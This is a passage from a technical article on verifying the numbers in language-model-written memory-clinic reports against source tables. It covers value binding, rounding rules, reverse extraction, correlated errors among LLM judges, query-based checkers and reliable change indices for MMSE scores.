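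Weaker models do much worse. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine open models answer questions about tables and counted the answers that cited a value wrongly or left out a required one. The share ranged from 6% for gpt-oss-20b to 46% for Llama 4 Scout. When Qwen3-8B wrote descriptions of tables, which is closer to writing a report, 18% of them contained such an error. Telling the same model to match every cited value exactly to the table lowered its error rate on the questions only from 14.0% to 12.5%.

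Yang and colleagues also noticed that a model often repeated its first error, because it relied more on its own earlier text than on the table. A model that gives a wrong volume in the body of a report is therefore likely to repeat it in the summary, so agreement between the two doesn't show that either is right.

Long tables are harder to copy. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026), some models reliably copied 100 numbers into program code, but none copied 300 or 500 without a mistake. The example patient's table is far shorter, but a table of more than 132 brain structures, like the one Zamai and colleagues used, would have more than 300 values by the third visit.

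### Matching numbers to cells

The check takes five steps.

1. Find every number in the report. A search pattern can pick out the digits, as in *T2R-bench* (2025), a benchmark for reports written from industrial tables. The program also needs a list of number words, or it will miss "two points lower". It should skip digits that belong to a name, such as the 13 in ADAS13.
2. Put each number into a standard form. The program turns 2,950 mm³ into 2.95 mL, a hyphen into a minus sign, and every date into one format. It has to know the language of the report, because "2,950" can mean 2.95 in Dutch or German. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) converted numbers and dates in a similar way before comparing 185 fields from ultrasound reports.
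3. Bind each number to a test, side, visit and unit. The result is a small record such as "hippocampal volume, left, first visit, 2.95, mL".
4. Look up the cell for that test, side and visit, and compare the number and unit with it under the rounding rule for that variable.
5. Go through the required cells and list every one that the report never states correctly.

The prepared table for the example patient has no row for her age, so the program would flag the "74" in the faulty report as having no source. Suppose the clinic has since added that row. The steps then give this result:

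| Number in the report | Bound to | Value in the table | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Age, first visit | 74 | Match |
| two | Number of visits | 2 | Match |
| 24 | Months between visits | 24 | Match |
| 27 | MMSE, first visit | 27 | Match |
| 25 | MMSE, second visit | 25 | Match |
| 2.95 | Left hippocampal volume, first visit | 3.10 mL | Value error |

The sentence "Her MMSE score fell from 27 to 25" doesn't name either visit, so the program needs a rule that in "from A to B", A is the value from the earlier visit and B is the value from the later one.

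Value precision is the share of mentioned values that are correct, and value recall is the share of required cells that the report states correctly:

$$\text{value precision} = \frac{\text{correct mentions}}{\text{all mentions}}$$

$$\text{value recall} = \frac{\text{required cells correctly reported}}{\text{all required cells}}$$

The faulty report mentions three measurements and gets two right, so its value precision is 2/3, or 67%. The clinic required ten measurements: the MMSE, the CDR, the left volume, the left z-score and the right volume, each at two visits. Only the two MMSE scores are correct, so value recall is 2/10, or 20%. The second-visit volume counts as missing because the report attaches its digits to the first visit. The clinic also required the words "not done" for the amyloid scan. A search for that phrase shows that it is missing, but it has no number, so it doesn't count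 toward precision or recall.

A clinic has to decide beforehand which numbers to count. If it also counts the age, the number of visits and the interval, precision rises to 5/6, or 83%, although the report is no better. A report can also reach perfect precision if the only number it gives is one correct score, so the two figures should be reported together.

### Why the bare number is not enough

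A simpler program would search the table for each number in the report and accept any that it finds. It would accept the misplaced 2.95. It would also accept a false MMSE score of 24, because the table contains "24 months", and a false score of 30, because the table contains "27 out of 30". Such errors happen more often when the table holds more numbers.

The bare search also rejects valid numbers. Nam, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation*, used a language model to write three research manuscripts from public data, then traced 136 numerical claims to the tables of results. Only 54% matched a table value exactly. Another 35% were rounded or derived from one, and 10% had no traceable source. The bare search would have rejected almost half of the numbers, although about three-quarters of those came from the tables.

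Distance in the text is not a good guide to binding either. In *Extracting Cognitive SLUMS Scores from Unstructured National Veterans Clinical Notes with AI*, Ouyang, Rizk and colleagues (2025) selected notes in which a number appeared within 500 characters of the name of a cognitive test. This rule is sensible for choosing notes to read more closely, but it would connect every number in the faulty report to the MMSE, because the whole report is shorter than 500 characters.

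Ordinary code can match each number to its measurement if it knows the sentences in advance, as with a template. Free prose varies too much for this, so a language model is probably the better tool. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026), which concerns tables from clinical trials, sensibly uses a language model to match varied labels to the right concept and code to make the numerical decision. For patient reports, the model would do step 3 and code would do the rest.

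#### Finding which detail is wrong

The most useful work on binding comes from the related problem of checking whether doctors' and nurses' notes agree with the hospital's database. In *EHRCon* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2024), annotators took 4,101 items from 105 notes on intensive care patients at an American hospital and checked them against 13 database tables. For each item, they wrote a database query that specified the name, value and time. If the query returned nothing, they removed one condition at a time and ran it again. If removing a condition produced a result, that condition was the one that didn't match the database.

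This works well on the faulty report. A query for a left hippocampal volume of 2.95 mL at the first visit returns nothing. Dropping the value from the query returns 3.10 mL at the first visit, and dropping the visit instead returns 2.95 mL at the second. The program can't determine whether the value or the visit is wrong, but it can show a reviewer both rows, which is much more helpful than a message that the number is wrong.

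Kwon and colleagues found that 1,168 of the 4,101 items disagreed with the database, and 56% of the discrepancies involved time. More than half of those were off by exactly one hour, which may have been caused by the record software rather than the staff. People wrote these notes, so the figures don't measure how often a model would make such errors, but they show that time deserves its own check.

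The annotators also needed rules for vague times. They required an exact match when a note gave a full date, and allowed a day on either side for phrases such as "around the time of patient admission". When a discharge summary gave no time, they accepted a record from anywhere in the hospital stay. This last rule wouldn't suit a memory clinic. If a report stated that the left hippocampus measured 2.95 mL and named no visit, the rule would accept a value from any visit, although a reader could easily take it for the baseline. It would be better to require reports to name the visit for every repeated measurement, and to count a value without one as not correctly reported.

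### Rounding rules for each variable

Code has already rounded every value in the prepared table. If the instructions forbid the model to round again, the program can require equality after step 2. The rules for the example patient would be as follows.

| Variable | Rule | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMSE | Exact whole number | 27 | 26 |
| CDR, global score | Exact, and a score that exists on the scale | 0.5 | 1 |
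| Hippocampal volume | Exact to 0.01 mL after conversion | 3.10 mL, 3.1 mL, 3,100 mm³ | 3 mL |
| z-score | Exact to 0.1, with its sign | −1.2 | 1.2, −1 |
| Date of visit | Exact to the day | 4 March 2024 | 4 March 2026 |

The program should treat 3.1 and 3.10 as the same number. *WildTableBench* (2026), a test of how well models read pictures of tables, treats 0.1 and 0.10 as equal but still rejects answers that omit or reorder values.

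Coarser rounding makes some errors impossible to detect. In whole millilitres, the left hippocampus measures 3 mL at both visits. To one decimal place, the left hippocampus at the first visit and the right at the second both measure 3.1 mL, so a report could swap the two values undetected.

A clinic that prefers fewer decimals should round once, from the original measurement. A volume of 2.949 mL rounds to 2.9, but if the table already shows it as 2.95, rounding again gives 3.0. The report and the checker could then have different values even though nobody miscopied anything.

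Some systems use a percentage margin instead, but no single margin, fixed or relative, suits every row of a clinical table. *MM-ReportBench* (2026) has three models write database queries for each numerical claim, and accepts the claim if at least two agree within 1%. For the left hippocampus volume of 3.10 mL, this margin is 0.03 mL, so the program would reject 2.95 but accept 3.12, the right side's volume at the second visit. For a calendar year, the margin is about 20 years, so the program would accept 2026 as the year of the first visit.

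### Reading the values back out of the report

In reverse extraction, a model or program reads the finished report and fills in an empty copy of the table. Code then compares the copy with the original field by field.

Maliha and Kabir (2026) used this method in *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* on 1,190 records from a public heart disease dataset. Each record had 11 fields, including age, sex, chest pain type, blood pressure, cholesterol and ST depression (a downward shift on a heart tracing). They wanted realistic narratives for testing whether language models could predict heart disease. They identify the models only as GPT and Gemini.

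A model first turned each record into a one-line summary and then into a paragraph in the style of a clinical note. Next, a model compared the paragraph with the original record and rewrote the paragraph if it found missing or contradictory values. A model then extracted the values from the corrected text and converted them back into the dataset's codes. Categories had to match exactly, but numbers could be off by any amount under 0.5.

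On average, 94.61% of the fields in a report matched. Only 539 reports (45.3%) matched on every field, but 1,135 (95.4%) scored at least 90%. Each report has 11 fields, so one mismatch gives a score of 90.9% and two give 81.8%. The published figures therefore fit 596 reports with one mismatch and 55 with two, a total of 706 mismatches. With so few mismatches per report, the average is high even though more than half of the reports have at least one.

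These results are for narratives that a model had already corrected. Maliha and Kabir don't report the score before correction, so the study doesn't show whether the correction helped.

#### The tolerance

Maliha and Kabir used the margin of 0.5 to allow for minor rounding. A difference that small matters little for a cholesterol level of 289 mg/dL, but ST depression is normally recorded in tenths of a millimetre. A narrative could change 0.6 mm to 1.0 mm, a common threshold for an abnormal exercise test, and the field would still count as a match.

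The margin would be too wide for the example patient's scans. It would accept 2.95 mL in place of 3.10 (a difference of 0.15) and a z-score of −1.6 in place of −1.2 (a difference of 0.4). All four of her hippocampal volumes lie within 0.27 mL of each other, so a report could swap the sides and visits in any way and still pass. The program would reject every such swap if the volumes were in cubic millimetres, so the margin depends on the choice of unit and has no clinical meaning.

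#### How small error rates add up

If each value is correct with probability $p$, and errors are independent, the chance that a report with $n$ values contains at least one error is:

$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1 - p^n$$

If each value has a 99% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that a 40-value report contains at least one error is $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or about 33%. For a report with the example patient's ten required values, it is about 10%. For 95% of 40-value reports to be free of errors, each value must be correct 99.87% of the time.

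Real errors aren't fully independent, but the formula can come close. It predicts an error in 50% of the Regensburg notes that Bateni and Abdolali audited, and 55% had one.

The assumption that mismatches fall at random fits Maliha and Kabir's results less well. It predicts that about 54% of reports would have no mismatches and 12% would have two or more, but the actual figures were 45% and 5%. This pattern would arise if one field failed in about half of all reports while the other ten nearly always matched.

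Maliha and Kabir don't break the mismatches down by field, but their printed sample points to a possible cause. It includes a description of a woman's chest pain as "type 4, indicative of typical angina". The study's list of pain types puts typical angina first and "asymptomatic" fourth, so the model seems to have given the right code the wrong meaning. If that happened throughout the dataset, correcting one line in the prompt might fix most of the failures. A count of mismatches for each field would have shown whether most of them involved chest pain type, and any clinic that uses reverse extraction should keep such a count.

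### When one model checks another

The chest pain sentence also shows how a wrong statement can pass. A model that reads it back may return code 4 because the text contains a 4, and the field will match. The field will fail if the model instead returns the code for typical angina.

In this study, language models wrote the text, corrected it and read it back, and only the final comparison used ordinary arithmetic. This process is circular because a model may miss an error for the same reason another model made it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined LLM judges, which are language models that grade model-written text. The judges marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer, and they especially favored models from their own family.

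A model from another company provides only a partly independent check. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often ten judges made mistakes on the same items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where zero would mean no linear relation. It was higher among the accurate frontier models, including those from different providers. Three judges that agree therefore provide less evidence than three independent judges would.

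A judge can also be misled by the text it is checking. Yang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find wrongly cited table values, and it overlooked some until they gave it the correct answer to each question. Nam and colleagues planted 27 defects in manuscripts and related files. A model from the same family as the one that wrote the manuscripts found 11, and ordinary code found all 27. This comparison favors the code, since many of the defects were in files that the model never saw. The model found two of the three numerical defects.

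Reverse extraction can avoid part of this problem, because the extractor only has to read the report and doesn't have to judge it. A few precautions make it safer:

- The extractor sees the finished report but never the source table, so it can't copy the expected answer.
- It must return "not stated" for any value that it can't find.
- For each value, it copies out the sentence that contains it. Code then confirms that the sentence is in the report and that the number is in the sentence.

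The third precaution catches an extractor that fills in a likely value instead of taking one from the report. It doesn't catch wrong binding, because the extractor can still put the right sentence in the wrong field.

An extractor can use fixed rules instead of a language model. *Curation of Mini Mental State Examination (MMSE) Scores* used search terms and fixed rules to pull scores from veterans' medical notes. Such rules miss unusual wording, but their mistakes are unrelated to those of the model that wrote the report. They suit a clinic whose reports follow a few fixed patterns.

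Reverse extraction should also be used alongside the number search from step 1, because the empty table has only one space for each value. If a report gives the first MMSE score correctly as 27 in one paragraph but as 26 in another, the extractor may fill in 27, and the completed table will match the original. The number search finds both numbers. Neither method detects a false statement that contains no number and fits no field in the table.

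### How often extractors make mistakes

The closest evidence for brain scans comes from Mouheb, Pomp and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports*. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 947 Dutch reports that neuroradiologists had written for patients at a memory clinic. The model did well with standard visual ratings, reaching 94% balanced accuracy (an average over the categories) on a scale of white-matter damage. It did worse with counts, extracting the correct number of microbleeds in 80% of reports and the correct number of infarcts in 66% when the prompt contained no examples. Adding three similar reports as worked examples raised these figures to 92% and 81%.

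The counts the model gave were mostly right. It mainly confused a count of zero with no count, and an absent finding with one that the report didn't mention. It also sometimes inferred a score that the radiologist hadn't given.

Both habits can make a checker miss errors. Suppose the example patient's report leaves out the CDR, and the extractor infers 0.5 from the rest of the text. That value matches the table, so the checker misses the omission. This is why the extractor needs "not stated" as an explicit answer and has to give the sentence that states each value.

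The Dutch reports were probably harder to read than a model's report would be, since most had no fixed structure. Two annotators who independently read 100 of the reports also had difficulty, each matching the agreed infarct count only 86 or 87% of the time.

Zhang, Jethani and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in extracting cognitive exam dates and scores*, had GPT-4 extract every MMSE and CDR score, with its date, from 722 clinical notes. Both tests appear in the example patient's table. A score counted only if the date was also right. For the MMSE, GPT-4 got the complete list right in 83% of notes. Among its errors in the notes that two people had reviewed, the researchers found 36 failures of binding (17 where it had reported a different test and 19 with a wrong date) and only three complete inventions.

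The CDR results were worse. Only 14% of the notes contained a CDR score, and GPT-4 sometimes reported another test in its place. Of the CDR entries it returned, 36% were correct. The authors also averaged the precision of each note, which gave 48%. A clinic that reports value precision should state which method it used, because pooling all entries gives more weight to long reports. GPT-4 produced these answers in June 2023, and current models would very likely do better.

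Some apparent extraction errors are faults in the reference data. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* found that a model's values matched routine research records in 83.8% of cases on its test data. However, when people checked the routine values against the notes, about 7.5% did not match. Testing an extractor therefore requires reference values that someone has verified.

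For CheckEHR, a checking system built by Kwon and colleagues, extracting items from the notes was harder than comparing them with the database. The system used GPT-3.5 to find items in the notes, turn them into small tables and write database queries. It correctly found and classified 61% of the items that people had labelled, and only 49% of the items it picked out were correct. When it turned items into tables, it sometimes added units that weren't in the note. When the researchers gave it the correct items and the finished tables for a quarter of the test data, it classified 93% of the items correctly.

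Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, followed this with a harder set of 8,042 items that also covers interpretations and changes over time. Their new system lets a model search the database with several tools. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it found and classified 73 to 80% of the items correctly, depending on the type of note. Clinically reasonable alternatives were also counted as correct. On the original EHRCon items, the system reached an F1 score of 86, 25 points above CheckEHR.

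Removing the tools for retrieving records by time and value hurt performance most, lowering the F1 score on the development notes from 75 to 71. Removing the tools that matched names to database items raised it slightly. The most common error was to reach a verdict before looking at enough records. A clinic can avoid this by having code fetch every row for a measurement, at both visits and on both sides, before any verdict is reached, which takes almost no computation with a 16-row table.

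None of these studies tested an extractor on reports that a model wrote from a table of brain volumes, so its error rate on the example patient's report is unknown. Small error rates add up for the extractor as they do for the writer. An extractor that reads each value correctly 99% of the time will misread at least one value in about a third of correct 40-value reports. A mismatch is therefore a reason to compare the sentence with the cell, but the program should not change the report automatically.

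## Checking measurements from several visits and statements of change

A program that only matches numbers to cells would accept the sentence "The left hippocampus grew from 3.10 mL at the first visit to 2.95 mL at the second." Both volumes match the table, as do the side, visits and unit, but "grew" is wrong because the volume fell. A statement of change relates at least two cells, so the program has to check that relation as well as the numbers.

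### Errors that repeated measurements make possible

The example patient's table has only two visits, but that is enough for several new kinds of error.

| Error | Faulty sentence | What the table shows |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped visits | "The left hippocampus measured 2.95 mL in 2024 and 3.10 mL in 2026." | 3.10 mL in 2024 and 2.95 mL in 2026 |
| Wrong baseline | "The left hippocampus lost 5.1% of its volume." | A loss of 4.8%; the writer divided by the second volume |
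| Reversed direction | "Her MMSE score improved from 27 to 25." | A fall on a test where higher is better |
| Wrong interval | "The left hippocampus lost 4.8% in the past year." | The same loss over 24 months |
| Average nobody recorded | "Her average MMSE score was 26." | Scores of 27 and 25, and no average |
| Trend from two points | "Her hippocampal volume is declining steadily." | Two volumes on each side |

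A third visit makes the baseline harder to check. If the left hippocampus measured 2.90 mL at that visit, it would have lost 6.5% since the first visit and 1.7% since the second. Both figures are correct, but "a loss of 1.7%" could mislead a doctor who assumes it covers the whole period. Reports should therefore name the two visits being compared in every statement of change.

A writer is more likely to get the direction of a change wrong when the numbers are negative. The patient's z-score fell from −1.2 to −1.6, but a writer who overlooks the minus signs will report a rise.

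The average of 26 hides the fall between the visits, just as the average temperatures in the Taiwanese nursing notes hid changes. The word "steadily" is also unsupported. A straight line fits any two points, so two visits can't show whether a loss was steady, sudden or already over. A simple rule is to reject words such as "steadily", "accelerating" and "trend" unless the table has at least three visits, though three noisy measurements are still weak evidence.

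### Turning a sentence into a calculation

Take the sentence "The left hippocampus lost 4.8% of its volume over 24 months." A model or a set of fixed rules first turns it into a record with these fields:

- measurement: left hippocampal volume
- earlier visit: first
- later visit: second
- relation: decrease
- size: 4.8%
- interval: 24 months

Code then fetches the two volumes and dates from the table and calculates the change itself:

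$$\text{percentage change} = 100 \times \frac{v_2 - v_1}{v_1} = 100 \times \frac{2.95 - 3.10}{3.10} = -4.8\%$$

The minus sign agrees with "lost", the size agrees after rounding, and the dates are 24 months apart, so the sentence passes. For the right hippocampus, the calculation is 100 × (3.12 − 3.22) / 3.22, or −3.1%.

The prepared table already lists these changes, so the program could look them up. It still needs the calculation for statements that have no row in the table, such as "The left hippocampus lost more volume than the right," where it computes both changes and compares them. This sentence is correct in both millilitres (0.15 against 0.10) and percent (4.8 against 3.1). If the hippocampi were very different in size, the two comparisons could give different results, and the report would have to specify millilitres or percent.

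Some calculations make sense only for some rows. A percentage change suits a volume but not a z-score, because a z-score of zero is only the reference group's average. A change from 0.1 to −0.1 would count as a 200% fall, although the volume had hardly changed relative to the group. The CDR has five ordered grades, so a rise from 0.5 to 1 doesn't mean that the dementia is twice as severe. The clinic should list the permitted calculations and the rounding rule for each variable.

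The program should also not calculate a change when the two volumes come from different software. The volumes from the two tools that Nobis and colleagues compared differed by more than the patient's total loss.

Finally, the record should store the direction of a change separately from its clinical meaning. A falling score indicates worsening on the MMSE but improvement on the ADAS13. Code can confirm "fell" by comparing the two values, but to confirm "improved" or "worsened" it also needs the table's note on whether higher scores are better.

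### How well models compare values without code

A clinic could skip the calculation and ask a language model whether the sentence agrees with the table. The best evidence on how well this works comes from *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, in which Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026) built a test called ClinicNumRobBench from the vital signs of 200 emergency patients, each with one to 50 sets of measurements. They report 1,624 questions, but the counts in their breakdown add up to 1,424.

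The questions cover four skills. Retrieval means finding one value at a given time, and arithmetic means calculating from one or more values. Comparison means finding when a value was highest or lowest, or when it first crossed a threshold. Aggregation means counting the records that meet a condition. A statement of change always needs retrieval and usually arithmetic or comparison as well.

Most of the 17 models answered more than 85% of the retrieval questions correctly, but some scored below 15% on comparison or aggregation. The table gives results for five of the models, first with the data in a labelled, structured format and then with the data written in the style of clinical notes.

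| Model | Retrieval (%) | Arithmetic (%) | Comparison (%) | Aggregation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 → 98.8 | 97.3 → 93.5 | 86.7 → 72.2 | 78.6 → 62.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 → 96.3 | 96.7 → 92.5 | 95.3 → 83.0 | 82.6 → 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 → 96.3 | 96.0 → 92.2 | 93.7 → 79.4 | 73.6 → 61.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100 → 92.1 | 79.2 → 73.0 | 63.5 → 40.5 | 41.8 → 30.9 |
| MedGemma 4B | 97.5 → 90.8 | 71.3 → 68.8 | 1.6 → 1.8 | 15.9 → 15.4 |

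The values were the same in both formats, so the wording alone made the questions harder. When Nguyen and colleagues changed one feature at a time, abbreviations such as "HR" and missing units caused most of the extra errors in counting. Changing the punctuation or the order of the measurements had little effect. These results support using full names and units in the prepared table. Faulty notes may explain a small part of the drop, since a manual audit found that 96% of the sampled notes were correct.

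Extra training on medical text often made models worse at these tasks. MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma, got under 2% of the comparisons right, while Gemma got 63.5%. The low score may be partly due to formatting, because an answer counted only if it matched the exact time. Another medical model, MediPhi, scored 22% on arithmetic, while the general model it came from scored 75.8%. The researchers ran the general model with its reasoning mode on, which could explain some of the gap. Two medical models whose training included worked reasoning did better than their base model on structured comparison and aggregation questions. A medical model is therefore not necessarily the safer choice for a clinic that wants to check numbers.

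Two visits are much easier to compare than 50, and the newest model in the test dates from 2025, so a strong model of late 2026 would probably make few mistakes on the example patient's table. Code would make no arithmetic mistakes, though, and it costs almost nothing to run.

### Models that write the query

Code can only calculate what the record specifies, so the difficult step is turning free prose into the right calculation. In several research systems, a language model writes that calculation as a database query or a short program.

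#### DOSSIER

*DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for checking statements about intensive care patients. One example is the claim that a patient's diastolic blood pressure was below 60 at least three times after a doctor first prescribed a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Separate software first finds the medical terms in the statement. A language model then writes a query in SQL, a standard language for searching databases, and specifies how many matching rows would make the statement true. The model receives the column headings but never the patient's records. The hospital's own computer runs the query, and the rows it returns are the evidence.

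The researchers tested DOSSIER on 4,250 statements they generated from 20 templates. With Claude 2, a model from 2023, it judged 84% of statements correctly when the answer was in one table and required no outside medical knowledge. It judged 69 to 75% correctly when the statement required such knowledge, for example which drugs are blood thinners. A version without the outside knowledge judged 96% correctly on templates that match real questions from doctors and nurses.

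Three small medical models that read the patient's records directly got only 27 to 53% of the statements right. This doesn't prove that queries are better than direct reading, because Claude 2 was a much stronger model than any of the three. The correct answer for half of the statements was "not enough information", so a system that always gave that answer would have scored 50%.

In 100 cases where DOSSIER correctly judged a statement true or false, the rows it returned always supported the verdict. Returning the rows is probably its most useful feature for a clinic, since a reviewer can check two rows faster than a model's explanation.

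Zhang and colleagues also examined 50 wrong verdicts. In 34% of them, the software had missed a medical term, an error that is unlikely with a short table whose rows have fixed names. Another 22% came from faulty logic in the query. For a statement about heart rates less than 142, the model wrote a query for rates of 142 or more. A checker is supposed to catch this kind of reversal, but here the checker's own query contained it and ran without an error message. When Claude 2 rephrased 500 of the statements in more natural language, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.8%.

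DOSSIER's treatment of empty results would also need to change. It returns "not enough information" whenever a query finds no rows, which is sensible in a hospital, where someone may have given a drug without recording it. But if a report states that the example patient's second MMSE score was below 24, a query for second-visit scores below 24 finds no rows, and DOSSIER would return "not enough information" even though the table contains a score of 25, which disproves the statement. The query should instead fetch the score, and code should then compare it with 24.

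#### Statements with "all" and "most"

Reports on several measurements often generalise, as in "Most measures worsened." In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested how well models write and check such sentences. They had GPT-5.5 create 100 artificial tables with 15 rows each, then asked four open models to write 20 statements about each table using words such as "all", "most", "some" and "no". Each model also wrote a Python program to check its own statements. The researchers gave it the column names at that stage but not the values, so it couldn't write the expected answers into the program.

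| Model | Statements its program judged true (%) | Agreement with people, on a sample (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.3 | 91.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 87.3 | 96.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.8 | 97.5 |

At least 96% of every model's statements referred only to things in the table, but the paper's own program counted about half of the smallest model's statements as false. Checking that a sentence mentions real rows and values therefore reveals little about whether it is true.

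Human reviewers disagreed with the programs on 211 statements in the sample. The programs had rejected 172 true statements and accepted 39 false ones. The published percentages imply that the sample contained about 480 false statements, so the programs missed roughly one in twelve. A clinic would care more about these misses than about the false alarms, which only take up a reviewer's time.

Some of the programs treated "most" as "all" and rejected the statement if even one row didn't fit. Others rejected "X or Y" when only one part was true. In at least eight cases, the program reported finding no rows that contradicted the statement but still judged it false. Eida and colleagues found most of these failures in the smallest model's programs.

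"Most measures worsened" also needs a definition of "measures". If the example patient's measures are the MMSE, the CDR and the two hippocampal volumes, three of four got worse and the sentence is true. "All measures worsened" is false because the CDR didn't change. If the program also counts the left z-score, the count becomes four of five. The clinic's rules should list the rows to count, because otherwise the writer and the checker may use different lists.

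When reports come from a fixed table, a model probably doesn't need to write new code for each sentence. The clinic can write and test a few functions once, such as the difference between two visits, the percentage change, a comparison of two rows and a count. The model then only chooses a function and fills in the rows and visits. It can still choose "increase" for a sentence that contains "fell", but that mistake is easier to spot in a short record than in a page of code. None of these studies tested this arrangement on patient reports.

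### Arithmetic change and reliable change

The calculation shows that the patient's MMSE score fell by two points, but measurement error alone could explain a fall of that size.

The reliable change index compares the difference between two scores with the difference that measurement error alone would produce. Murray, Vollmer and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing individual-level change in dementia research*, give a formula that simplifies to:

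$$\text{RCI} = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{SD\sqrt{2(1 - r)}}$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two scores, $SD$ is the standard deviation of scores in a reference group, and $r$ is the test's reliability. A reliability of 1 would mean the test has no measurement error. The 2 is there because both scores contain error. If nothing has really changed, about 95% of people will have an index between −1.96 and 1.96, so a value outside those limits counts as a reliable change.

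Feeney, Savva and colleagues (2016), in *Measurement Error, Reliability, and Minimum Detectable Change in the Mini-Mental State Examination*, provide the figures for the MMSE. They tested about 130 Irish adults aged 55 and over twice, usually about three months apart. The standard deviation was 2.07 and the reliability 0.75. For the example patient this gives:

$$\text{RCI} = \frac{25 - 27}{2.07\sqrt{2(1 - 0.75)}} = \frac{-2}{1.46} = -1.37$$

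Her index is inside the limits, so the fall isn't reliable by this standard. A fall of three points would give an index of −2.05 and would be reliable.

People often do better on a test the second time because they have practised it. The Irish group gained 0.3 points on average. Murray and colleagues describe a correction that subtracts the average gain of a healthy group from the patient's change. With this correction, her fall of 2 points becomes a fall of 2.3 and her index becomes −1.57, which is still inside the limits. The practice effect may well be smaller after two years than after three months.

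The code should use unrounded values here as well. In their worked example, Murray and colleagues round an intermediate result from 0.63 to 0.6 and get an index of 2.35 instead of the exact 2.24. Both are above 1.96, but rounding could change the result when the index is closer to that threshold.

#### Which reference figures to use

The threshold depends heavily on whom the researchers tested.

- **Mostly healthy older adults.** Feeney and colleagues calculated a minimum detectable change of 2.84 points, or three points in practice.
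- **Repeat tests at short intervals.** Jannati, Toro-Serey and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining eligibility assessment for Alzheimer's disease-modifying therapies*, cite a range of about 4.0 to 4.2 points. Some of them work for a company that sells a digital test for predicting MMSE scores, and a wide range makes its predictions look better.
- **People with Alzheimer's disease.** *Measurement error of the Mini-Mental State Examination among individuals with dementia* derives a figure of 5.5 points from the American retest study.
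- **People with Lewy body or frontotemporal dementia.** *Thresholds for meaningful change in Mini-Mental State Examination scores in rare dementias* puts the threshold between 4.1 and 7.1 points in two patient databases. These figures also include the decline that the disease normally causes between visits.

None of these groups matches a 74-year-old with a CDR of 0.5 whose visits were two years apart. The mismatch doesn't affect her result, because her two-point loss is below every threshold. A four-point loss would count as reliable under the Irish figures but not under the Alzheimer's figures. A clinic has to choose its reference group before it sees the scores and record the choice in the table.

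The basic index also assumes that the test is equally precise for everyone, which Murray and colleagues consider unlikely. More elaborate versions predict the second score from the first and can account for age, education and the time between visits. They need data from a suitable reference group, which a small clinic may not have.

#### What the report may state

An index inside the limits doesn't show that the patient is stable, because the test may be too imprecise to detect a real decline of two points. Such an index therefore supports neither "Her cognition declined" nor "Her cognition remained stable."

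The clinic can add a row to the source table with the value "Reliable change not shown (index −1.37, limits ±1.96)" and the reference group in the note. The table then entails the sentence "Her MMSE score was two points lower, which is within the range expected from measurement error." Without the row, the report should give only the two scores and the difference. The index can't be used to decide whether the report may also describe a change as "marked", which is a question about severity words.

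The same formula works for brain volumes if the clinic knows how reliable its scans are. The standard deviation in the example patient's reference group is 0.35 mL. If the reliability were 0.95, her loss of 0.15 mL would give an index of −1.36, and if it were 0.98, the index would be −2.14. So whether the 4.8% loss is a reliable change depends on the reliability of the scans, which her table doesn't contain. To find it, the clinic would have to scan people twice within a short time and measure both scans with the same software.

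### Scoring statements of change

To compare models or prompts, a clinic also needs a score for how well whole reports describe change. The usual scores for generated text measure this poorly. For example, the correct sentence "Her MMSE score fell from 27 to 25" shares seven of its eight words with the false sentence "Her MMSE score rose from 27 to 25", but almost none with the accurate paraphrase "She scored two points lower on the second test". A metric that counts shared words will therefore score the false sentence higher than the paraphrase.

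#### Summaries of home monitoring in dementia

Shukla, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, found a similar problem with more advanced scores. They had models summarise 100 days of sensor data, each day from the home of one person with dementia. Fixed rules identified the events that a summary should mention, such as a heart rate above 90 or an abnormal value that lasted at least 30 minutes. The researchers compared the share of events that each summary mentioned with three standard scores. Two, SummaC and AlignScore, estimate whether the source supports the text. For the third, GPT-4o-mini rated clarity from 1 to 5.

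| Model and input | Abnormal values mentioned (%) | Long-lasting events mentioned (%) | SummaC | AlignScore | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, raw data | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 4.00 |
| Llama 3 8B, calculated statistics | 33.3 | 40 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 4.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B, calculated statistics | 36.7 | 60 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 1.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, graphs | 45.7 | 100 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 2.71 |

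When given raw data, Llama wrote summaries that mentioned none of the events but tied for the best clarity rating. Gemini's summaries mentioned the most events but had the lowest AlignScore of the nine setups in the study. A clinic that chose its model by clarity or AlignScore could easily choose one that leaves out important events.

The event scores have limits too. A summary got credit only if it named the vital sign and called it abnormal, so "heart rate 96" without "high" counted as a miss. If reports must not add categories to the numbers, this rule would penalise correct ones. The scores for long-lasting events are all multiples of 20%, which suggests that the test contained very few of them. Only Gemini received graphs, so we can't separate the benefit of the graphs from that of a stronger model. The gain from calculated statistics is clearer, because the same Llama model went from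 0 to 33.3% when code did the arithmetic first.

#### Metrics from follow-up scans

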